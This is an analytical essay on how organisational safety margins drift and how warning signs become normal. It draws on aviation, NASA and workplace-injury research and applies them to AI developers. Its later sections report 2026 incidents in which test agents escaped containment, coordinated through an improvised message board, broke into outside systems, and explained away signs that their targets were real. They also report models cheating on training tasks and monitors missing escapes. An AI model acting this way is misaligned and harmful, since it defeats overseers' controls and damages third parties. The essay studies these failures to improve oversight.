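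Adding a margin may not help for long either, because people adapt to it. Rasmussen cites studies in which road users compensated for anti-lock brakes and for separate cycle paths. The psychologist Gerald Wilde explained such findings by risk homeostasis, the idea that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk steady. Rasmussen doubts that drivers track anything as abstract as risk. He thinks they respond to how the car handles as they approach the point of losing control, so when better brakes move that point, they adjust their driving to match. If new equipment makes the loss of control more abrupt, people who work as close to the limit as before have less warning and less chance to recover, so the improvement can make them less safe.

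An AI developer could use up a margin in the same way. If better containment halves the chance that an agent escapes during a run, and the developer responds by running twice as many agents, it can expect as many escapes as before. It gets more output at the same level of risk, which may be reasonable if somebody chose it. Rasmussen's few traffic studies are evidence that adaptation can use up a margin, but they do not establish that it always uses up all of it.

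### Making the boundary visible

People act on where they believe the boundary of safe operation is. Rasmussen accepts that safety campaigns can maintain a margin by countering the pressures that push work toward that boundary. But a campaign works only while someone keeps it up, and cost pressure never stops. He places more hope in finding the boundary, making it visible to the people doing the work, and letting them practise coping near it.

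He thinks a visible boundary may raise output too. A team that doesn't know where the boundary is needs one margin for ordinary variation and another for that uncertainty. Suppose the testers learn that they need 14.5 days and that illness or broken tools can delay them by a day. They can then plan for 16 days and give four of the original 20 back to production. They also know that 12 days is too few, which they couldn't have learned by comparing each release with the one before.

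Finding the boundary is hard. In tightly structured systems such as nuclear plants, engineers can analyse beforehand how accidents might unfold and how likely they are. Rasmussen wanted managers to monitor the assumptions behind this analysis once the plant is running. A safety argument for training an AI model could be used similarly. If it assumes that monitoring covers every network connection and that staff can stop the run within a minute, people can check both assumptions every day. But for less structured work, Rasmussen considered finding the boundaries an open research problem.

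Publishing a limit can also tempt people to work up to it. In a 2018 conference abstract, *Ethical outcomes in research*, Lando, Henriqson and Rodrigues worry that safety researchers who define acceptable limits help organisations push toward boundaries whose location nobody knows. Their argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but the worry is serious wherever the published limit is only an estimate. If the testers actually need 17 days, a team that plans for 16 because the published limit is 14.5 will wrongly believe it has left enough time. An organisation that publishes a limit should therefore also publish how uncertain that limit is.

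### Alaska Airlines and the stretched interval

*Why we need new accident models*, by Sidney Dekker, gives the best-documented example of gradual change. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California after part of its tail mechanism failed. On the MD-80, a nut travels up and down a threaded rod called a jackscrew to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. Without enough grease the nut's thread wears away, and if the thread fails the pilots can't control the aircraft's pitch. Mechanics therefore had to grease the assembly regularly and measure how loose the nut had become. The intervals for both jobs grew longer over the years.

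| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice, 1960s | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines shaped the maintenance guidance behind these changes. Dekker argues that each extension made sense to the people who approved it. They could count the hours it saved, but nobody could measure how much safety the airline had given up, and the aircraft kept landing safely. He stresses that the steps were small and that nobody broke a rule.

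He overstates both points. The 1987 change lengthened the greasing interval by 43% and the 1996 change by 59%, which are not small steps. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had greased the jackscrew adequately at the last scheduled date, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. A missed or inadequate greasing is a different failure from an approved interval that is too long, although a longer interval leaves fewer chances to correct the mistake.

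Dekker is more convincing about why nobody noticed the trend. Technicians did not have to record the wear they measured, and the manufacturer had expressed no interest in the figures. In 1996 the airline's greasing limit changed from flight hours to eight calendar months, which made the new limit harder to compare with the old one. At the aircraft's last wear check, in 1997, the play between nut and screw was 0.040 inches, the maximum permitted. Six days later, after a more favourable measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service with the same parts.

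Incident reports would not have revealed the trend either. Before 1985, going more than 2,500 hours without a wear check might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 the approved interval was almost four times as long. People report departures from the current norm, so a reporting system tends to miss a change in the norm itself. Mechanics often greased the jackscrew at night, outdoors, through openings barely big enough for a hand, and Dekker sees no reason why they would have reported something they did every time.

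Dekker's main case for the concept of drift is that older accident models do not explain how holes form in an organisation's layers of defence, or why competent people saw nothing wrong. Those models only describe the holes, which investigators can find after an accident. Dekker wants organisations to monitor their own adaptations, and to treat resilience as the ability to recognise a boundary and steer back from it.

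### What the simulations add

To simulate Rasmussen's diagram, modellers must specify how strongly each pressure acts and how quickly people respond. Modellers who did this reproduced the behaviour he described. Pressure to improve performance shifted the limit that people treated as acceptable, and the simulated organisation could end up at very high risk of disaster. The forces he named are therefore enough to produce drift in principle, but the simulation cannot show how common drift is, because the modellers built those forces in.

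A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Leveson built a model of NASA's programme to develop new spacecraft, using interviews with 44 NASA employees. In the model, which Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, describe, managers apply schedule pressure in proportion to how far the work has fallen behind:

pressure = K × (planned share of work completed − actual share completed)

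K represents schedule pressure, and when it is zero, managers ignore delays. The group raised K from 0 to 10 and separately varied the pressure to finish safety analyses on time over the same range. Very aggressive schedule pressure changed the completion date by less than 2% and had little effect on cost, but it greatly reduced safety. In the model, overworked engineers burn out and make mistakes, and correcting those mistakes takes up the time the pressure was supposed to save.

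In the model, giving safety analyses high priority greatly improved safety and also reduced cost, because the analyses arrived early enough to influence the design and engineers had less to redo. High schedule pressure combined with low safety priority also reduced cost, because the programme finished earlier, but the resulting system was less safe. A manager who looked only at spending could not tell which approach had produced the savings.

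Dulac and colleagues warn against focusing on the exact numbers. Their safety score ranks simulated programmes against each other and is not proportional to the chance of an accident. The saving from early safety work also depends on the assumption that engineers will have to correct unsafe designs later, at greater expense. A company that can sell a flawed product and never correct it might not save anything by doing safety work early.

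The group also varied the plan. It kept the schedule at eight years but varied the requirements from six to ten years' worth of work, and the staff and budget by up to 20% above or below the baseline. Programmes with too much work and too few resources finished later and produced less safe systems, because managers responded to the delays with pressure that weakened the safety analyses. An unrealistic plan can therefore start to erode safety before anyone proposes cutting a test.

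A newer model adds a regulator. Its equations appear in *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, the supplement to a paper on man-made disasters. When a technology is new, it fails often and people learn from the failures. As common failures become rarer, the perceived risk falls, the regulator trusts the operator more, and the two agree to keep less capacity for preventing disasters. Meanwhile the operator keeps looking for productivity. The safety of its operations, O, falls at this rate:

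drift = (unused productivity ÷ target productivity) × O ÷ T

Here T is a time constant. While the productivity gap stays the same, this term removes a constant fraction of O in each period, just as the test team lost 5% of its days at each release. In the model, a disaster occurs only when the likelihood of a dangerous event, L, exceeds the prevention capacity, C, so the margin between them can shrink almost to zero without causing one.

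The process depends on the assumption that people judge the risk of a disaster by how often ordinary failures occur. If the regulator tested the prevention capacity directly, it would have less reason to relax after several years with few failures.

### Gambles, normal accidents and sensible relaxation

A manager who knows that testing takes 14.5 days but releases the model after ten is gambling, because she has compared her plan with the boundary and accepted the risk. People who drift compare their plan only with the previous release, if they compare it with anything. A rule about who may accept a risk can restrain a gambler, but it does little for people who don't realise they are accepting one.

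Real cases can mix drift and gambling. When Alaska Airlines staff returned the aircraft to service in 1997, they knew that one measurement had put the wear right at the limit, so that decision was closer to a gamble than extending the maintenance intervals was. Drift also makes later gambles look smaller. An emergency cut to 10 days of testing looks drastic when the norm is 20 days, but modest once the norm has drifted to 12.

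The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents concerns how a high-risk system is built, which *It's time to step it up* summarises as whether its parts interact in simple or complex ways and how tightly they are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly reaches the others. Such a system could have a serious accident in its first week, even with full staffing and every check in place, whereas drift takes time. Drift can still make the accidents Perrow described more likely, because removing slack tightens the coupling, as in the hospital that had no empty beds.

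Relaxing an excessive rule is often sensible, as with the clipped radio calls at Frankfurt. The Alaska wear checks are a borderline case. Checking at every major inspection meant a check every 2,500 hours, while the manufacturer recommended one every 3,600, so the airline had a good argument for checking somewhat less often. But it scheduled the check for every other inspection, which raised the interval to 5,000 hours, well past the recommendation.

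### Is drift visible only afterwards?

After a disaster, an investigator could find material for a story about drift in almost any organisation. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a 2024 article on healthcare, calls it a seemingly universal truth that early warning signs come to light after major accidents. Readers should be cautious about such findings, because investigators who know the outcome also know which signs to look for. Dekker uses hindsight bias to defend the people involved, but his own account also starts from the crash and works backwards.

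Rasmussen and Dekker also chose cases that ended in disaster. If nine in ten airlines lengthened their maintenance intervals in those years, the airline that crashed would probably have done so too, even if the intervals played no part in the accident. To link the two, researchers would need the intervals and the jackscrew wear at the airlines that didn't crash. A better study would choose organisations before anyone knew the outcome. Fatal accidents are so rare that the study would probably have to measure something more common, such as wear.

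The most damaging objection is that nobody has measured the boundary. If people learn where it was only from an accident, they can call the same change drift or adaptation depending on whether an accident follows. Dekker also asserts that all open systems are "continually adrift inside their safety envelopes". If so, drift cannot be used to identify which organisations are in danger.

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tries to give the model units. His example is the retry, in which software repeats a failed request. Retries rescue some requests but add work, so operators may limit the share of all attempts that can be retries. The margin is that limit minus the current share, which means that any change in the margin has two parts:

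change in margin = change in limit − change in retry share

In each of two recorded runs, software made 100 first attempts and 20 retries, so retries made up 16.7% of all attempts, under a limit of 50%. Both runs had a margin of 33.3 percentage points, but the share of retries had just fallen to that level in one and risen to it in the other. A single reading would not have shown this difference. Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20% for the run in which the share had risen, which reduced the margin to 3.3 points although the software had done nothing new.

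He also found that the measurements lost their meaning unless someone updated them as the software changed. Engineers split, merge and replace components, so a count attached to an old component may no longer measure the same thing. Over eight recorded runs, a monitor that kept its original labels could make 129 assessments and misjudged compliance with the limit in 48 of them. A monitor with updated labels made 304 assessments with no errors.

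This answers part of the objection, because it shows that direction and distance are measurable before anything fails. But operators chose the limits, and Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing them leads to failure. His measurements also leave out the organisational pressures that Rasmussen was trying to explain.

### Tests that separate drift from learning

Rasmussen warned, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Accident counts are a poor channel. According to *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal*, an article on safety management, it has long been accepted that measures based on bad outcomes cannot capture the true state of a changing system, but good early indicators are still hard to find. An organisation can nevertheless check several things while nothing is going wrong.

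The easiest evidence to gather is the reason someone gave for a change and the date they wrote it down. A team that has learned something can point to a result about the hazard from before the cut, such as a new tool finding every known problem in fewer days. A drifting team is more likely to cite the launch date or say that nothing has gone wrong so far. The date matters because a reason written after the cut may be a rationalisation.

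Records should also compare present practice with a fixed starting point, using the same units. For example, 12 days of testing now can be compared with 20 days three years ago only if the test period covers the same work. If staff now do half of that work during the training phase, the drop in days overstates the loss of testing. When the margin changes, records should show whether people changed the limit or the way they work, because a developer can widen its margin on paper by relaxing its own threshold without making anything safer.

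Dulac and colleagues suggest watching for signs in safety decisions, such as how often managers overrule safety staff, how many safety requirements remain unmet, and how much time people get to review safety analyses. If testing is shorter because it has improved, there is no obvious reason for overrulings or unmet requirements to increase. If they rise as the test period shrinks, pressure is the more likely explanation.

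The direction of past changes can also be a sign of drift. A team that learns from its results should sometimes lengthen its tests, for instance after a nasty surprise. If each change were equally likely to lengthen or shorten the tests, ten cuts in a row would happen about once in 1,000 times. Steadily improving tools could also produce such a run, so it justifies a closer look but does not prove drift.

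The most direct way to check whether the shorter tests are as good as the old ones is for the team that now tests for 12 days to run the full 20 on some models and count the serious problems that appear only in the last eight days. Suppose the team used to find such a problem in one release out of four. If the shorter tests are as good, it should now find none in the extra days. Three clean results would not be enough evidence, because a team whose tests had not improved would still get three in a row 42% of the time. With 11 clean results, that chance falls to about 4%. Eleven repeats take 88 extra days of testing. If the team can't delay launches, it can run the extra days afterwards, but users will already have any model that fails.

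## How warning signs come to seem normal

The team that cut its testing from 20 days to 12 had no warning sign to explain away, but other organisations see one and look into it, then get used to it. People come to accept a warning sign or a broken norm as normal because no disaster follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a fault its engineers had known about for years.

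Normalisation differs from drift in that it changes how people interpret warning signs rather than what they do, so a team can keep all 20 days of testing and still normalise the warning signs it finds. Suppose the team catches a model trying to get around its restrictions. Staff investigate, find no damage, log the behaviour as a known quirk and release the model. When the next model does it more often, they already have a name for the behaviour and a precedent for releasing anyway. Normalisation can also contribute to drift, because people who think a warning sign is harmless have reason to spend less time on it.

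### The O-rings on *Challenger*

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Under the original design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and counted on the second ring as a backup. Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly in NASA's records: a sign of danger, a formal acknowledgement of the risk, a review of the evidence, a formal decision to accept the risk, and a launch. Each successful launch then became evidence at the next review.

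The standard thus changed from allowing no erosion to allowing as much as engineers thought a ring could withstand. When erosion on one flight reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, NASA called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was built to carry.

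On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They wanted to wait until the boosters' O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight, when gas had blown past a ring. NASA managers challenged the data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

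Barkett and colleagues argue that a launch schedule that had already slipped several times gradually reversed the burden of proof. A contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. They couldn't, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold. When evidence is limited, the side that has to prove its case usually loses, so assigning the burden of proof can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the data.

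The data were stronger evidence that temperature affected ring damage than they seemed that night. The discussion focused on flights with damage, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The commission also considered the flights without damage. All four flights with rings at 63°F or below had some damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

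NASA redesigned the joint and reorganised its safety work, but the same pattern recurred with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. The foam was not supposed to fall off and hit the orbiter. It came off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which investigators had pictures, and NASA began to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In January 2003 a piece struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, which might have provided proof of danger, but managers saw no such proof and did not pursue the request. *Columbia* broke up on its return, and seven more astronauts died.

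### Did the managers know what they were risking?

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed the agency's procedures for accepting risks and had recorded their decisions openly. She had expected to find rule-breaking, which would have fit a simpler explanation that the managers weighed lives against the schedule and chose the schedule. Scholars call this the "amoral calculator" model. The managers also had little to gain from such a gamble. A day's delay would have done far less harm than losing a shuttle and its crew, so even cold-blooded managers would have waited if they had believed the engineers.

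The night before the launch fits her account less well than the years leading up to it. During a break in the teleconference, a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, which sounds like someone making a choice. The engineers who objected had not come to see the cold as normal. Kroll and colleagues treat the launch as a limit case because people spoke up repeatedly, but pressure at NASA and Thiokol kept their warnings from deciding the outcome. Who had the authority to stop a launch explains more about what happened on 27 January than normalisation does, though normalisation explains why NASA was still flying with eroding O-rings in 1986.

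Outsiders often can't tell whether people relaxed a standard knowingly or sincerely believed they were being careful. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank, in which the risk department found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department then changed a core assumption in its model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors destroyed it. The staff may have sincerely thought the old assumption was wrong, or they may have wanted a better result. Punishment may deter people who relax a standard knowingly, but people who believe they are being careful, like those whose standards slip gradually, need someone who remembers the original standard.

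### Thirty releases without a failure

Normalisation is persuasive because a clean record really is evidence of safety. It is just much weaker evidence than people expect. Suppose a developer has made 30 releases without a serious failure, and each release had the same chance p of causing one. The chance of 30 clean releases is then (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

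p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

So the record is compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. The developer would need 299 releases without a failure to lower that upper limit to 1%.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*. With that record, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of losing a crew was about 12% per flight, but some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000. The programme ended with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. At that rate, a run of 24 safe flights would happen about 70% of the time. Even the 87 safe flights between the two accidents lowered the upper limit only to 3.4%.

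AI developers can learn less from a clean record, because the calculation assumes that releases are alike, which was largely true of shuttle flights but is not true of successive AI models. If only the last three models are similar enough to count, the upper limit on the failure rate is 63%, so three clean releases are almost no evidence of safety.

The calculation also assumes that people notice every failure. If they miss half, the limit for 30 apparently clean releases doubles to 19%. Failures can go unnoticed for months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. In March, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour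 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR reasonably treated those weeks as one consideration among several, and its statement about public use remained correct after the discovery. But the model's known record in March did not include the January break-in.

### The argument that AI developers are normalising

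In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI developers are predisposed to fail as NASA did. Their first premise is that four mechanisms come before such disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for how divided work and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. The paper's example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had long handled small faults informally, without reporting them. When a valve stuck open, they misunderstood what the reactor was doing.

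This premise has decent support. The paper presents three case studies and cites a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in all five industries it covered, from healthcare to oil and gas. Barkett and colleagues concede that they chose cases that had been thoroughly investigated, and that such cases cannot show how often the mechanisms lead to disaster.

Their second premise is that all four mechanisms now operate at AI developers at once, but the evidence for this is uneven. They cite four works for the claim that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof, as at NASA. Three of these were published between 2014 and 2018, so they could contain only predictions about how a race would affect today's developers, not observations. On false assurance, they point out that developers treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and they cite the Hugging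 Face incident to show that the danger is real. The incident shows that containment failed, but it would be evidence of false assurance only if staff had trusted the containment because of earlier clean runs.

The evidence for structural secrecy comes mainly from safety researchers who left and publicly criticised their employers, such as Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. They knew the companies from the inside, but satisfied colleagues had less reason to speak. The evidence of weak oversight is the strongest of the four, since anyone can read the policies that developers write for themselves and see who enforces them. Barkett and colleagues add that people learn to evaluate a frontier model by building one, so outsiders fall further behind each year. They compare this with the 737 MAX, where Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's certification work.

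A third premise is that AI has no mature safety standards, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. This makes normalisation easier but also harder to identify. NASA's engineers departed from an existing norm that gas should not touch the O-rings. A study of AI developers needs a similar norm, and the best candidates are the companies' own rules, such as the rule that a model under test must not reach the internet.

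The paper concludes from these premises that a company can complete every safety process and still move toward disaster. NASA's launch reviews prove that this is possible, but NASA also postponed many launches over faults its reviews had caught, so its history doesn't show that such processes offer little protection.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Full evidence of normalisation exists only after a failure, so they have no conclusive proof. One would also expect resignations and rewritten policies from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure an eroded O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just how models behave. AI developers also know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and Barkett and colleagues can only assert that this knowledge is not enough. They propose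 that later research test whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or in response to competitors' moves, which would suggest normalisation.

### When the rush never ends

Kroll and colleagues (July 2026) examine people's state of mind when they receive warnings. In what they call permanent rush cultures, organisations make up for delays elsewhere in a project by taking time from safety work. The US Navy shortened an overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion* by leaving out safety-critical work, because it wanted the vessel back in service during the Cold War. The *Scorpion* sank in 1968. The cause has never been settled, so the case is better evidence that rushing cuts safety work than that it causes accidents. At Chernobyl, managers postponed a safety test for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying power to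 factories with end-of-quarter quotas. The test fell to a late shift that did not recognise how dangerous the reactor's condition had become.

A single rushed week is a warning sign because people know they are skipping something and may mean to go back to it. If every week is rushed, people stop noticing the hurry, and nobody remembers what the work included when there was more time. Kroll and colleagues see signs of this in AI: talk of a race, rapid product cycles, and trial versions that other companies already depend on. They don't measure how rushed AI developers are.

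The error budgets used by many large internet companies offer a precedent for keeping a warning sign's meaning fixed. An error budget is the amount of failure that managers agree to tolerate in a service. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used those minutes, the company delays new features. The company decided beforehand what an outage would mean, so nobody has to argue about whether the latest one was serious. Leaders can overrule the limit, but they must explain themselves afterwards. Kroll and colleagues note that this works partly because outages damage a company's own reputation. A company has less reason to hold itself to such a limit when the harm would fall on others.

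### The tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. These incidents count as normalisation only if staff had seen earlier signs, recognised that something was breaking a norm, and accepted it. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and the company has published the dates when its staff saw that they were not doing so.

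| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Tests and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that stopping was not required |
| 5 July | After a shared service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
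| 19 July | Another alert | Staff stopped the tests and, a day later, linked them to the attack on Hugging Face |

Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

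The decision of 27 June comes closest to normalisation. Staff saw a warning sign, investigated, traced the activity to a hacking test and let the work go on. Their explanation was correct, but everyone expects hacking in such a test, so it is easy to miss when a model starts attacking the wrong target.

The response on 5 July looks more like structural secrecy. OpenAI treated the discovery as a security incident and repaired the fault, so it had not accepted the fault as normal. But OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board that a team had seen in May. Responders had identified the board again on 27 June. The leaders therefore approved a repair to a software flaw without knowing that agents had been using the service to work together.

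A third problem was that nobody was measuring some of the signals, so staff could not have grown used to them. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The company's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, were not running on the hacking tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the episode as a failure to act on several warnings. That is fair, but the public record does not explain why it happened. OpenAI has not published why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue, whether anyone disagreed, or whether a deadline played any part. Outside investigators did not examine those questions either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mainly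 covered the agents' conduct between 7 and 13 July, and its terms excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI has also described its own responsibility in slightly different ways, conceding in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to a faster response but writing "should have" in its summary of the same day. There was also little time for a habit to form, because the whole sequence took less than seven weeks, compared with more than four years for the O-rings.

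According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its models that they had no internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected by mistake. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, so staff can't have come to see this immediate fault as normal.

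Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and were reckless in pursuing the task. It had already described milder forms of both tendencies in the reports it publishes with its models, including a case in which a model looked for users' credentials. Anthropic had therefore documented a fault and released models that still had it, which resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings. But it was also training models to behave better, and its later models are less prone to explaining away evidence. The record doesn't show how much weight Anthropic gave the earlier signs when it decided to release the models.

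The clearest evidence of normalisation comes from Anthropic's training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by spring the company was producing new training tasks faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged tasks that a model could pass by cheating, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use. Anthropic does not say how often this happened. It can easily happen when most flags are false. If, say, 19 flags in 20 were false, a reviewer who dismissed every one would have a 60% chance of getting through the first ten without a mistake.

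Anthropic's record also contains evidence that it had not fully accepted cheating as normal. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and put those back only after fixing them.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI has paused some of its training and now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models at or above a set level of capability use tools in training or tests. The most important change for the present question is the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, work must stop unless staff can show that the alarm is false.

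The rule still depends on what counts as a false alarm. Responders in June knew which test had caused the alert, and a tired responder could dismiss an alert with a known cause as false. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must always escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the June alert. It is also deciding who may stop a run and who must approve a restart. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

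Anthropic paused its hacking tests and added a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, its outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, since models given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. Anthropic also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The access includes records from outside the period of the incidents, and its terms are broader than those OpenAI set for its outside investigators.

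Automated monitors can also miss a warning sign when it comes with a reassuring explanation. When Anthropic tried a new set of monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the worst one because they relied on the model's written reasoning, which said its targets were simulated. The company is also tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. Blind second reviews of a random sample of dismissed flags, similar to those suggested for the ten code reviewers, would show whether the tighter rules work.

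## What workplace studies show about pressure, injuries and cost

Investigators studied *Challenger*, the Alaska Airlines jackscrew and the Zeebrugge ferry because each ended in disaster. Economists and accounting researchers use injury records from thousands of workplaces, most of which never had a disaster, to compare workplaces under more pressure with those under less. Most of their results suggest that pressure raises injuries, but studies disagree on whether preventing injuries reduces output.

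### Firms that only just meet their forecasts

Financial analysts forecast a listed company's earnings per share, and the share price can drop sharply if the company falls short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used these forecasts to identify companies under pressure. They reasoned that a company that hits its forecast exactly, or beats it by no more than two cents a share, has often strained to do so. A company that beats it easily had less need to strain, and one that misses badly probably could not have reached it.

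According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when firms were under the most pressure. The injury records came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual sites. The median was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at firms that just met their forecasts and 3.69 at the rest. At a site of 1,000 people, that difference is five or six more injuries a year.

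Caskey and Ozel examined whether work pace and spending could explain the difference. At the firms under pressure, a 10% rise in production per employee went with about 1% more injuries, compared with other firms. That link is too weak for pace alone to explain most of the gap. The measure also can't separate people working faster from people working longer hours. Injuries also rose as these firms cut discretionary spending, a broad category that includes safety training and supervision. Companies don't publish their safety spending, so Caskey and Ozel couldn't tell how much of the cuts came from safety.

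The main weakness is that the researchers inferred pressure from whether a company hit its forecast. That method counts a company that strained but missed by a cent as unpressured, and one that hit its forecast by luck as pressured. Such errors would probably make the gap in injuries look smaller than it is. Companies that regularly hit their forecasts may also differ from others in ways that affect injuries. Each site reported only a yearly total, so the data can't show whether the additional injuries happened in the rushed weeks before the accounts closed.

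The gap varied by setting. Among firms under pressure, injury rates were more than 6% lower at sites with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states where employers paid high premiums for injury insurance. Rates were also lower at firms that relied heavily on government contracts. Caskey and Ozel suggest in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that managers in these settings find it harder to overlook what an injury costs.

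### Why a boom can hurt miners

If pressure came only from a lack of money, injuries would fall when business was good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explain why they might rise instead. In their model, a firm chooses how much to produce and how much safety equipment to pay for, so as to maximise

profit = p × q − κ × A(q, T, E) − R × E

Here p is the price of the product, q is output, A is the number of accidents, and κ is the firm's cost per accident. T is safety training, which uses working time and so falls as output rises. E is the amount of safety equipment, and R is the firm's cost of financing each unit of it.

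A higher price for a firm's product affects accidents in two opposing ways. It raises accidents by increasing the opportunity cost of safety, which is the income a firm gives up when it spends time on training or maintenance instead of production. If an hour of training costs a mine $1,000 in lost ore, it costs $1,200 after the price of ore rises by 20%, but it prevents no more accidents than before. The higher price also lowers accidents by loosening the firm's financial constraint, the limit on what it can afford or borrow, so the mine can replace worn-out machinery. Theory alone can't predict whether total accidents will rise or fall.

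Charles and colleagues tested the model on American metal mines, using quarterly records from 1983 to 2015 and the prices of 16 commodities. World markets set those prices and no single mine can move them, so a price rise is close to a natural experiment. After a 1% rise, hours worked rose by 0.33% and injuries per full-time worker by 0.15%. At that rate, a 20% price rise would mean about 3% more injuries per full-time worker. Inspectors also found 0.13% more violations of safety rules for each 1% rise in price, which suggests that managers had moved effort away from safety.

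To isolate the effect of money, the researchers looked at mines whose owners also mined something else. When the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more cash to spend at both, but an hour of work at the gold mine is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the price of what these sister mines produced reduced a mine's own injury rate by 0.021%. That is much smaller than the effect of the mine's own price, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because nobody observed how much of the extra cash moved between mines.

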